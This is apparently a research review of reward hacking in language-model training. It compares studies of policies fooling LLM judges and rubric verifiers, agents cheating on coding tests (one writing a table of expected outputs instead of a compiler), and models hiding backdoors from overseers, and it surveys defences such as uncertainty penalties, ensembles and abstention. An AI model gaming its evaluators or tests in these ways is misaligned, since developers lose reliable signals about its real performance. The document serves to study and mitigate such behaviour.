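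The later fooled fraction correlated more strongly with the judge's skill than with the gap. Its rank correlation was −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). Policies fooled the larger judges less within each series that had more than one judge, but size did not predict this well across series. Against the smaller policy, the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

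The evidence on speed is weaker. In both pairs of combinations that Wang chose in advance, the policy facing the larger gap fooled its judge sooner. In the first pair, the combination with the smaller gap took 3.5 times as many steps to reach a fooled fraction of 0.5. But that fraction is slightly above the level where runs against the strongest judge settled, so some of them reached it very late or never. At a fraction of 0.3, the factor is 2.6. In the second pair, the factors were 1.9 and 1.6. Across all 12 combinations, neither the gap nor the AUC clearly predicted speed. Because there were only two policies, the gap is the log-odds of the AUC minus one of two constants, so the two are hard to separate as explanations.

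Tripling the size of the policy didn't increase exploitation overall. Of the four judges used with both policies, the larger policy exploited three less than the smaller one did, though in two cases only slightly. It exploited the strongest judge more, but that difference disappeared once Wang accounted for correct solutions that the automatic marking had misread.

The wrong solutions that judges accepted were fluent and contained ordinary mistakes. One followed the right steps until the end, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Of 220 accepted solutions that an AI agent classified, 127 set up the problem incorrectly and 54 made arithmetic errors. None relied on meaningless strings like those that Lyu and colleagues planted. The policies seem to have drifted towards mistakes that their judges tend to miss. This doesn't require any knowledge that the solutions are wrong.

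Judges accepted more solutions while the policies got no better. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's test solutions at the start and 91% after 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With the weakest OLMo judge, accuracy fell to 2%. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations.

To check whether the judges were responsible, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers only. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges had prevented a real improvement for that policy. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. It may have had almost no honest improvements available in such a short run under any reward, like a market with hardly any noise traders.

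Most of the judges were at least as large as the policies, whereas developers worry more about policies larger than their judges. The only smaller judge, Qwen3 0.6B, solved 58.5% of the test problems, about as many as the policy it judged. The policy fooled it about as quickly and thoroughly as it fooled the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge, which had a similar AUC. This comparison provides no evidence that the gap between policy and judge matters, but the policy fooled both judges almost completely, so any effect would have been hard to detect. The study also used a single type of problem, judges that answered without reasoning, and only two to four runs per combination.

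Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy against a weaker frozen judge and found that weakening the judge further made hacking start sooner. A weaker judge has both larger errors and a wider capability gap with the policy, so either could explain the result.

### One weak verifier and three sizes of policy

A cleaner test holds the evaluator fixed while the policy grows. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions. A language model called the verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged the answer to meet. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, checked the answers against the same criteria.

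Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the verifier had newly begun to give credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the verifier for medical questions, the rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Exploitation hardly varied with policy size, even though the 32-billion-parameter policy is much more capable than the 7-billion-parameter one and the capability gap between policy and verifier therefore differed greatly.

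With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger OpenAI model, as the verifier, the 7-billion-parameter policy's exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend. Over all of training, the weak verifier wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one.

These figures allow a rough check on the quadratic law. Before training, the weak verifier disagreed with the panel on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of scientific ones, while the strong verifier disagreed on 8% of each. When a criterion can only pass or fail, the variance of the error is close to the share of disagreements. σe² was therefore two to three times as large for the weak verifier, so the normal model would predict two to three times as much exploitation, rather than the sevenfold difference observed. The comparison is loose because wrongly credited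 criteria differ from exploitation loss, but it suggests that errors measured before training can understate how much worse a weak evaluator will do.

The verifiers often gave credit when an answer contained only one of two things a criterion required. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both verifiers, so the policies were apparently finding more instances of the same kinds of error and few new loopholes. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

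Even the strong verifier could not compensate for incomplete criteria. When judges compared whole answers without the list of criteria, they preferred the original model's answers to those of the policy trained with the strong verifier. Training made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. This looks more like moral hazard than adverse selection, since the policy did worse on what the criteria did not cover.

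### Judges larger than the policy

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that policies kept improving as the judge grew well beyond them. If the capability gap between policy and judge were what mattered, a judge as capable as the policy might have been good enough.

One experiment trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write short stories. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, a judge chose one, and training made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. These judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and had been trained on the choices of a larger "gold" judge with 32 billion. The gold judge had learned to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and was right about 79% of unseen pairs. It also rated the trained policies on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of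 10 to 1.

Some judges answered directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. A policy with 4 billion parameters reached a rating of 1488 with a direct judge of its own size, 1549 with one twice as large, and 1719 with the largest. At these ratings, the gold judge would prefer the stories of the policy with the largest judge to those of the policy with the 4-billion-parameter judge about 79% of the time. Across all the combinations with direct judges, the fitted rating rose by about 136 points for each doubling of the judge's size and 176 for each doubling of the policy's. Larger reasoning judges also helped, but less consistently, and the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

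The effect of a stronger policy depended on the type of judge. With a direct judge of 4 billion parameters, larger policies did better throughout. With a reasoning judge of the same size, larger policies peaked sooner:

| Policy size (parameters) | Step at which the gold rating peaked |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion | near the end of about 460 steps |
| 4 billion | about 320 |
| 8 billion | about 130 |

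Between steps 320 and 460, the 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The gold judge would prefer the earlier stories about 85% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter policy still reached the highest peak gold rating of the four policies, so a developer who knew when to stop training would have chosen it.

These curves suggest that stronger policies can exploit the same judge sooner, which neither Gao and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues found. Some of the difference may come from how the policies were compared. Gao and colleagues compared them at the same KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues compared them at the same training step, when one policy may have moved further than another. Each curve also comes from a single run, and Raychev and colleagues didn't identify what caused the early peaks.

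More accurate judges did not reliably train better policies. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than direct judges did at every size, but the direct judge produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate experiment, Raychev and colleagues trained policies with the same reasoning judge at different stages of the judge's own training. The judge produced a better policy when its accuracy was 79.2% than it did later, when its accuracy had risen to 82.3%.

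Wang measured judges' skill on the policies' own solutions, while Raychev and colleagues measured it on stories by human writers. This difference may explain why Raychev and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Wang's finding that more skilled judges were harder to fool. The loss formula depends on the evaluator's errors on the reference policy's answers, and accuracy on human writing may not predict those errors well.

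The gold ratings may also be unreliable. One highly rated policy began 94% of its stories with the same line, so it may have exploited errors in the gold judge. The gold judge answers directly, like the judges that performed better, and every model in the main experiments is from the Qwen3 series. When another Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the direct judge's policy in 42 of them, which is no better than chance.

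### Do stronger coding models cheat less?

*SpecBench* seems to show that stronger models exploit evaluators less. It gives coding agents 30 tasks, from a data-file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents can see and run tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the instructions require. *SpecBench* measures hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller differences, though even the strongest models had some.

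But every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the difference between its visible and hidden pass rates is close to the share of hidden tests that its program fails. A smaller difference mostly means that the model writes better programs. In the formulas, this is a rise in κ, the policy's skill at the task, and is weak evidence about ρ, its knowledge of the evaluator's errors.

Many of the failures weren't attempts to cheat. One agent's database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written each feature separately and the parts couldn't share information. Deliberate exploits were rare but severe. An agent asked to write a compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible tests. The table passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent had already found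 a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the program chose the table because it selected only by score on the visible tests.

Longer programs left more room for failures that the visible tests missed. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but raised it by 25 points on the compiler task.

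*ImpossibleBench* (2025) comes closer to isolating exploitation, because a model can pass its tests only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the strongest coding model tested, cheated on 54% of one set of tasks. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7, so being better able to cheat doesn't necessarily make a model cheat more often.

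Using a larger policy and a better evaluator together can also reduce hacking. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger policies hacked less, but the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the better of two rewards. The worse reward still pointed in the wrong direction on average at that size.

### The same gap in different games

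A single curve relating exploitation to the capability gap would have to fit many kinds of task. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, looked for such curves in four games between an overseer and a model trying to get past it. In one game, a model hides a backdoor in a computer program and the overseer tries to find it. The researchers gave each model an Elo rating for general ability and another for its skill in each role. The probability that the overseer wins is

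1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's skill − overseer's skill)/400)).

In their model, skill in a role stays flat until general ability reaches some minimum, then rises in a straight line, then levels off. The slope can differ between the two roles. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to the overseer's skill but only half a point to the opponent's. Making both models 400 points more capable then moves the contest 200 points in the overseer's favour and roughly triples its odds of winning, even though the gap in general ability is unchanged.

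The slopes differed from game to game. In debates, where two models argued opposite sides before a judge, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the backdoor game, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. At a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated success rate of oversight ranged from 9.4% to 51.7% across the games, even with the best choice of intermediate overseers. The highest rate was for debate, where guessing would succeed half the time.

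Within a single game, oversight usually became less successful as the gap in general ability grew. But models with greater general ability weren't always better at deception. In the backdoor game, stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder for overseers to spot. Engels and colleagues prompted models to play these roles without training them, so their curves don't show what happens when a policy trains against one evaluator for thousands of steps.

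### The three predictions

The results on policy size have two possible explanations. Small policies may already have learned nearly everything they can about a weak evaluator's errors, in which case exploitation has levelled off as predicted. Or larger policies may learn no more about those errors than smaller ones do. Deciding between these explanations requires measuring that knowledge directly, as Beigi and colleagues did by questioning their coding models. In that experiment, larger models had more knowledge of the loopholes and used them more, but the experiment didn't vary the size of the evaluator's errors separately.

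The prediction about frozen evaluators has more support. When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward kept growing. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the exploitation rate with the weak verifier rose and then leveled off at a high level, so the policy was still receiving new undeserved credit at the end. Wang's strongest judge is an exception, because the fooled fraction settled at around 0.4 even without a penalty. The normal model allows errors of any size, but when a judge can only accept or reject, the policy may run out of wrong answers it can learn to get past the judge.

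| Prediction | Score | Main evidence | Exceptions and missing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation depends on the evaluator's errors and the policy's knowledge of them, not on the capability gap | Supported for errors; untested for the combination with knowledge | Wang; Mahmoud and colleagues | No experiment varied errors and knowledge independently |
| Exploitation of a given evaluator levels off as policies become better informed | Untested | Policy size made little difference for Gao and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues | Sudden shifts in Pan and colleagues; earlier peaks for larger policies in Raychev and colleagues |
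| Exploitation keeps growing while the evaluator stays frozen, unless a KL penalty stops it | Supported for weak evaluators | Gao and colleagues; Mahmoud and colleagues | It levelled off without a penalty against Wang's strongest judge |

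## Can an uncertainty penalty do the work of a spread?

A market maker covers its losses to informed traders with a spread. The nearest equivalent for an evaluator is to lower the scores it is least sure of, and researchers have tried several ways of measuring that uncertainty. The resulting penalties often help, but most are based on how unsure the evaluator is about an answer, while the developer's loss depends on how wrong the evaluator is about the answers the policy chooses.

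### How large the markdown should be

An evaluator that followed Glosten and Milgrom's rule for regret-free quotes would lower each score by the expected error given that the policy chose that answer.

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose again that value and error are independent and normally distributed across the reference policy's answers to a prompt. An answer that scores R points above average then has an expected error of R · σe²/(σV² + σe²). The best of n answers scores κn · √(σV² + σe²) above average, where κn is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying the two gives

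required markdown = κn · σe² / √(σV² + σe²).

κn is 1.77 for 16 answers and 2.83 for 256. With σV = 1, the required markdowns are:

| σe | Best of 16 | Best of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 5.06 |

The evaluator is equally accurate in both columns, but searching through 16 times as many answers raises the markdown by 60%.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* derives the same formula and checks it against experiments in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. When each rewrite was tested on only 16 questions, the winner's true lead over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. Multiplying the measured leads by an estimate of this ratio brought their average within 0.6 percentage points of the true figure, down from 5.0 points. Yet in complete runs, none of the more cautious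 rules for accepting a rewrite reliably beat accepting whatever scored higher, so estimating how much the winner is overrated doesn't necessarily help to find a better one.

### A markdown that varies between answers

Deducting the same amount from every answer to a prompt does nothing, because training responds only to differences between their scores. The markdown therefore has to be larger for some answers than for others. Suppose half of π0's answers to a prompt are of a familiar kind, with σe = 0.5. The other half are of an unfamiliar kind, worth one point less on average, with σe = 2. Value varies equally within each kind, and β is 1. Training on the raw scores raises the share of unfamiliar answers from 50% to 71%, because the kind with larger errors supplies more of the very high scores. Deducting

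σe² / (2β)

takes 2 points off the unfamiliar answers and 0.125 off the familiar ones. The unfamiliar share then falls to 27%, exactly what training on true value would produce. The policy still favours overrated answers within each kind, so the scores remain too optimistic, but it no longer moves towards a kind of answer just because the evaluator judges it badly.

This calculation is an inference from the normal model. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derived the same deduction in another way in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They imagine an adversary who can replace the developer's beliefs about an answer's reward with more pessimistic ones, subject to a penalty of β per nat of change. If those beliefs are normal with variance σ², the adversary lowers the expected reward by σ²/(2β), net of this penalty. The deduction doubles when β is halved, so it grows with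 the amount of optimization, as a spread should. For simplicity, they used the same β for the adversary and the policy, but they note that the two could differ.

### Scoring with an ensemble

To use such a rule, the developer needs an estimate of the uncertainty for each answer, and an ordinary reward model outputs only one number. The most common solution is an ensemble, a group of reward models that all score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. For three hypothetical answers scored by five models, the rules give:

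| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.99 | 1.8 |
| Bad, four models fooled | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1 |
| Bad, all five fooled | 4.2, 4.1, 4.0, 3.9, 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.99 | 3.8 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the sound one, and both cautious rules correct this. All three rules put the third answer first.

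Hahami and colleagues treat these rules as versions of one expression, −β · log[average of exp(−r/β)], where r is a model's score and the average is over the models. The expression approaches the mean score when β is very large and the minimum score when β is very small. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance. The weight on the variance should therefore depend on β, but Coste and colleagues tuned it separately.

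Variance is hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five models, the typical error in the estimate is about 71% of the true variance. The normal formula can also deduct too much when β is small. At β = 0.25, it gives the second answer in the table a score of −5, which is lower than any of the five models' scores, while the full expression gives −0.6.

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, which further complicates ensembles. If one model scores every answer to a prompt three points lower than the others do, the minimum will usually be that model's score, whatever the answers are like. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. But *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained on the same data whose scores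 differed by more than constant offsets.

### What disagreement misses

Each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. Averaging reduces only the second part. The shared part remains in the average, and the penalty misses it because it causes no disagreement among the models.

Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared across models, and σV is 1. With a single model, the best of 16 answers is overrated by 1.25 points. Averaging five models cuts the error variance to 0.6 and the overestimate to 0.84. Adding more models can't bring the overestimate below 0.72. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that additional correlated judges add votes without adding proportionate information.

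If errors are normal and equally variable for every answer, the amount of disagreement about an answer is independent of the error in its average score, so a disagreement penalty only adds noise to the selection. If a developer sets the penalty to deduct an average of 1.25 points when σe = 1, the right amount for the best of 16 answers, it will deduct no more on average from the best of 256, which is at least 0.75 points too little. A disagreement penalty can improve the selection only if some answers are harder to judge than others and the models disagree more about those.

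Early experiments gave mixed evidence on whether penalizing disagreement among reward models helps. Coste and colleagues trained groups of five reward models, differing only in their random seeds, on preferences from a much larger gold model. In some experiments, they randomly reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over single reward models by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. They tested two cautious rules, one using the lowest score in the group and the other subtracting a penalty for variance from the mean, and neither led to overoptimization. The plain mean avoided overoptimization with clean labels but not with noisy ones, so penalizing disagreement was useful when the labels were noisy.

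In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent the remaining overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then turned each into five reward models, also with different seeds. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two reward models from different pretrained models each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretrained models. On Reddit summaries, answers picked by a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time.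 That rose to 87.3% with five reward models from the same pretrained model and 90% with five from different ones.

Most of that gain came from averaging. The mean was usually the best method or close to it, and subtracting the standard deviation or taking the minimum gave a slight improvement only with smaller models on the summarization task. The normal model would predict roughly this result if disagreement is a weak indicator of which answers are overrated.

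Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for errors that all five models shared. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers used a list format. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the reward came from human preferences, and became shorter and dropped numbers when it came from a check on factual consistency. All the models scored these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Ensembles often estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases, but training can lead the policy to answers far from the data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

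Language models acting as judges can also fail together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on school mathematics problems against several evaluators. Its accuracy improved at first, then declined while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

### Lower confidence bounds

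An alternative is to ask how much evidence the training data provides about an answer of this kind. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyzed this approach in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assumed that an answer's true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their estimator, called pessimistic maximum likelihood, works in three steps:

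1. Find the weights that make the labelers' choices most probable, as in ordinary reward modelling.
2. Collect all the weights close enough to those to remain plausible given the data.
3. Judge each possible policy by the plausible weights that are worst for it, and choose the policy that does best on this test.

Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the estimated reward gives a lower confidence bound, which the true reward probably exceeds. The penalty is larger for features that the comparisons seldom tested. If labelers' comparisons tested accuracy 10,000 times and humour 100 times, with equally large differences between responses, the weight on humour is about ten times as uncertain. A policy that relies on being funny would receive a correspondingly larger penalty.

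Zhu and colleagues proved that an uncertainty penalty can matter however many comparisons the developer collects. In one example with four possible answers, choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward still falls short of the best choice by at least 0.1 on average. With the penalty, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. This guarantee is useful only if the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's answers.

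The method also needs a reference point, because comparing answers can't establish the value of a feature they all share. If every answer is in English, for example, the value of writing in English is unknown, and a naive bound would deduct an enormous amount from all of them. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure features relative to a typical answer. This removes the uniform deduction, which would not have helped the policy choose between answers.

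### AdvPO

A neural reward model doesn't come with a fixed list of features. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) used the numbers in its last layer instead, in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. A reward model's final step multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds them up. Write h for the list of numbers for an answer, and M for a matrix that sums up the lists for all the answers in the preference data. The uncertainty of the answer's score is then

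b · √(hᵀ M⁻¹ h),

where b depends on the data and the desired level of confidence. The result is small if the data contained many answers with a similar h, and large if it contained few. The developer calculates M⁻¹ once, so checking a new answer is much cheaper than running several reward models. The mathematical justification assumes an infinitely wide network.

Zhang and colleagues tested the estimate while training a 7-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size. The estimated uncertainty generally rose as the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models followed this gap less closely, especially on Reddit summaries.

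The training method, AdvPO, then looks for the plausible weights that are worst for the policy as a whole. Penalizing each answer separately is more severe. If the reward model might either overvalue or undervalue length, separate penalties would mark down long answers for the first possibility and short answers for the second, though both can't be true. AdvPO considers one possibility at a time. It also measures the policy's reward relative to a set of acceptable reference answers, to avoid excessive caution.

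GPT-4 and human labelers compared the resulting answers in pairs:

| AdvPO compared with | Assistant dialogues: won / lost | Reddit summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| The same, with reference answers | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Three-model ensemble with a penalty for each answer | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |

On summaries, AdvPO's wins exceed its losses by 57 points, but by only 16 when the competing method also gets the reference answers. Much of this advantage therefore seems to come from having good examples to compare with. The remaining 16 points are better evidence for the uncertainty penalty.

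### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

The most informative recent test, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), increased the amount of search while keeping the reward model fixed. A 3-billion-parameter language model produced up to 512 answers to each problem, and the reward model chose among them. To measure uncertainty, Yu, Wu and Block trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, and the size of the error is used as the penalty.

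The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct, first at the best number of samples and then at 512:

| Method | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

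On GSM8K, the penalty almost eliminated the decline when its weight was high enough. The formula for the required markdown suggests that the weight should matter. With a weight of 0.2, accuracy peaked at 79.5% but dropped to 72.5% by 512 samples, so a markdown that is adequate for a small search can be much too small for a large one. With a weight of 0.8, accuracy peaked at 82.1% and dropped only to 81.0%.

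On the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked best. The network had seen only GSM8K problems, so it could hardly have learned which answers to those tests were correct. Yu and colleagues found that the network favoured answers in the required format, while the reward model favoured long ones. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was wrong and was not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. This suggests that some of the improvement came from a preference for the expected format, which may not help on tasks where good answers are unusual.

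Larger networks reproduced the reward model's features more accurately, including those of unfamiliar answers, but this did not improve the penalty. They ended with accuracies of 78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller networks.

Developers can also use uncertainty to reduce a score's influence without lowering the score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) does this when comparing answers to the same prompt, and reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets. In market terms, this is more like trading smaller quantities than widening the spread. The most striking result for uncertainty penalties, a 93.6% reduction in hacking in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), comes from simple grid worlds, so it is weak evidence about language models.

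### Measuring errors on the answers that get chosen

None of these penalties directly measures the evaluator's error on the answers the policy chooses. To estimate that error, the developer needs to know how the evaluator performs on similar answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gets this information from the existing comparisons. It retrains the reward model with more weight on comparisons between answers that the current policy is more likely than π0 to give. The correction becomes unreliable when the policy moves to answers that are rare in the data, because a few comparisons then receive most of the weight.

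*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a regret-free quote with a method called PET. The starting policy generates 64 answers to a prompt, and PET selects the one the reward model scores highest. It then adjusts the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to a reference answer, while still requiring the model to predict the human comparisons well. After many repetitions, the reward model gives high scores mainly where the comparisons support them. Similarly, a dealer would cut the bid on whatever people are most eager to sell, unless good evidence showed it was worth the price.

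Xu and colleagues trained summarizers with about 1 billion parameters on the original and adjusted reward models. A larger language model compared their summaries with ones written by people:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Original | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Adjusted | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Adjusted | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

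The adjustment prevented a collapse without a KL penalty, even though the policy moved 114 nats from its starting point. Xu and colleagues estimated the adjustment by choosing the best of 64 answers, which moves a policy by at most about 3 nats, so it remained useful far beyond that amount of search. On this task, however, the final policy was barely better than one trained on the original reward model with a KL penalty. The advantage was clearer when the policies had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. There, the model that supplied the preferences also provided the true reward, and PET scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for the original reward model with a KL penalty.

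## When should a reward model decline to give a score?

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a market maker must refuse to trade when informed traders are so numerous or so well informed that no price would let it break even. An evaluator is in a similar position when its verdicts no longer separate good answers from bad ones. In the example of a judge and 100 answers, the regret-free score after training was 0.60 for both accepted and rejected answers, and training on equal scores has no effect.

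An evaluator that always gave regret-free scores would never need to decline, because its scores would already reflect its uncertainty. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues for rewards of this kind, where about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are correct, and this remains true as the policy changes. Keeping it true is the hard part, since nothing in the example judge's verdicts showed that they had become less reliable.

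Declining has a drawback that Glosten and Milgrom pointed out in markets, which is that once a market closes, there are no trades to learn from. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) addresses the same problem in a system that decides when a language model's answer is safe to use. The system also checks the answers it withholds, because otherwise it could never establish that a looser threshold would be safe. Checking a random tenth of all answers would take less work and would raise the guaranteed limit on the expected delay by at most a factor of ten.

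### What to pay for an unscored answer

When an answer has no score, the training algorithm can leave it out of the update, give it a fixed reward, or send it to a person or a better checker. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a model learns to estimate the probability of reward hacking, and the trainer leaves out any reply that contains no readable probability. The verifier in *VICT* (2026) adjusts an existing reward but leaves it unchanged where evidence is missing. *JURY-RL* (2026) rewards an answer once a theorem prover has proved it correct, and applies a separate fallback rule when the prover reaches no conclusion. The judge in *VeriCUA* (2026), which assesses agents that operate graphical interfaces, can return "uncertain" and have a second program inspect the interface for more evidence.

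The choice matters because a policy can learn to produce answers the evaluator won't score. Suppose that easy and hard prompts are equally common, and that scored answers average 0.8 on easy prompts and 0.4 on hard ones, or 0.6 overall. On a hard prompt, the policy can give an ordinary answer that scores 0.4, an evasive answer worth 0, or an unusual answer worth 0.9. The evaluator can't score the last two or tell them apart.

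| Treatment of unscored answers | Reward for evasive answer | Reward for unusual answer | Result on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the overall average | 0.6 | 0.6 | Both become more common |
| Pay the minimum | 0 | 0 | Both become rarer |
| Leave out of the update | None | None | Neither changes |
| Send to a reliable checker | 0 | 0.9 | Only the unusual answer becomes more common |

If unscored answers receive the overall average reward, the policy gains 0.2 by evading a hard prompt and loses 0.2 by evading an easy one, so it learns to evade wherever its honest answers are weak. Giving unscored answers the minimum reward removes that incentive but also discourages the policy's best work when that work goes unscored. Leaving an unscored answer out of training has the same effect as giving it the average reward for its prompt, which is 0.4 for the hard prompt, because the algorithm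 rewards answers only for beating that average. The policy then learns nothing from unscored answers, whether they are evasions or its best work.

The reward for an unscored answer is also a quote, and it is regret-free when it equals the average value of the answers that go unscored. If one in three of these is unusual and the rest are evasive, that level is 0.3. But evasive answers are usually easier to produce, so a reward high enough to attract them will lower the average value of unscored answers.

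In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length that ignored whether the policy answered. The share of responses with an answer in the required form fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Responses grew until they reached the length limit, and the answer was supposed to come last, so the limit may have cut off the answers rather than the policy having learned to evade the questions.

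Giving doubtful answers the minimum score can do lasting damage, as Yue and Vance (2026) found in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. With a lenient judge, the models learned to answer everything, so Yue and Vance raised the judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The judge then accepted only answers to which it gave a probability above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

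The training questions included 12 capitals of former states that one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, named correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of these answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals that it had known. It still knew most of them. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right. In a test with a more lenient grader, changing only the 12 verdicts by hand raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the problem.

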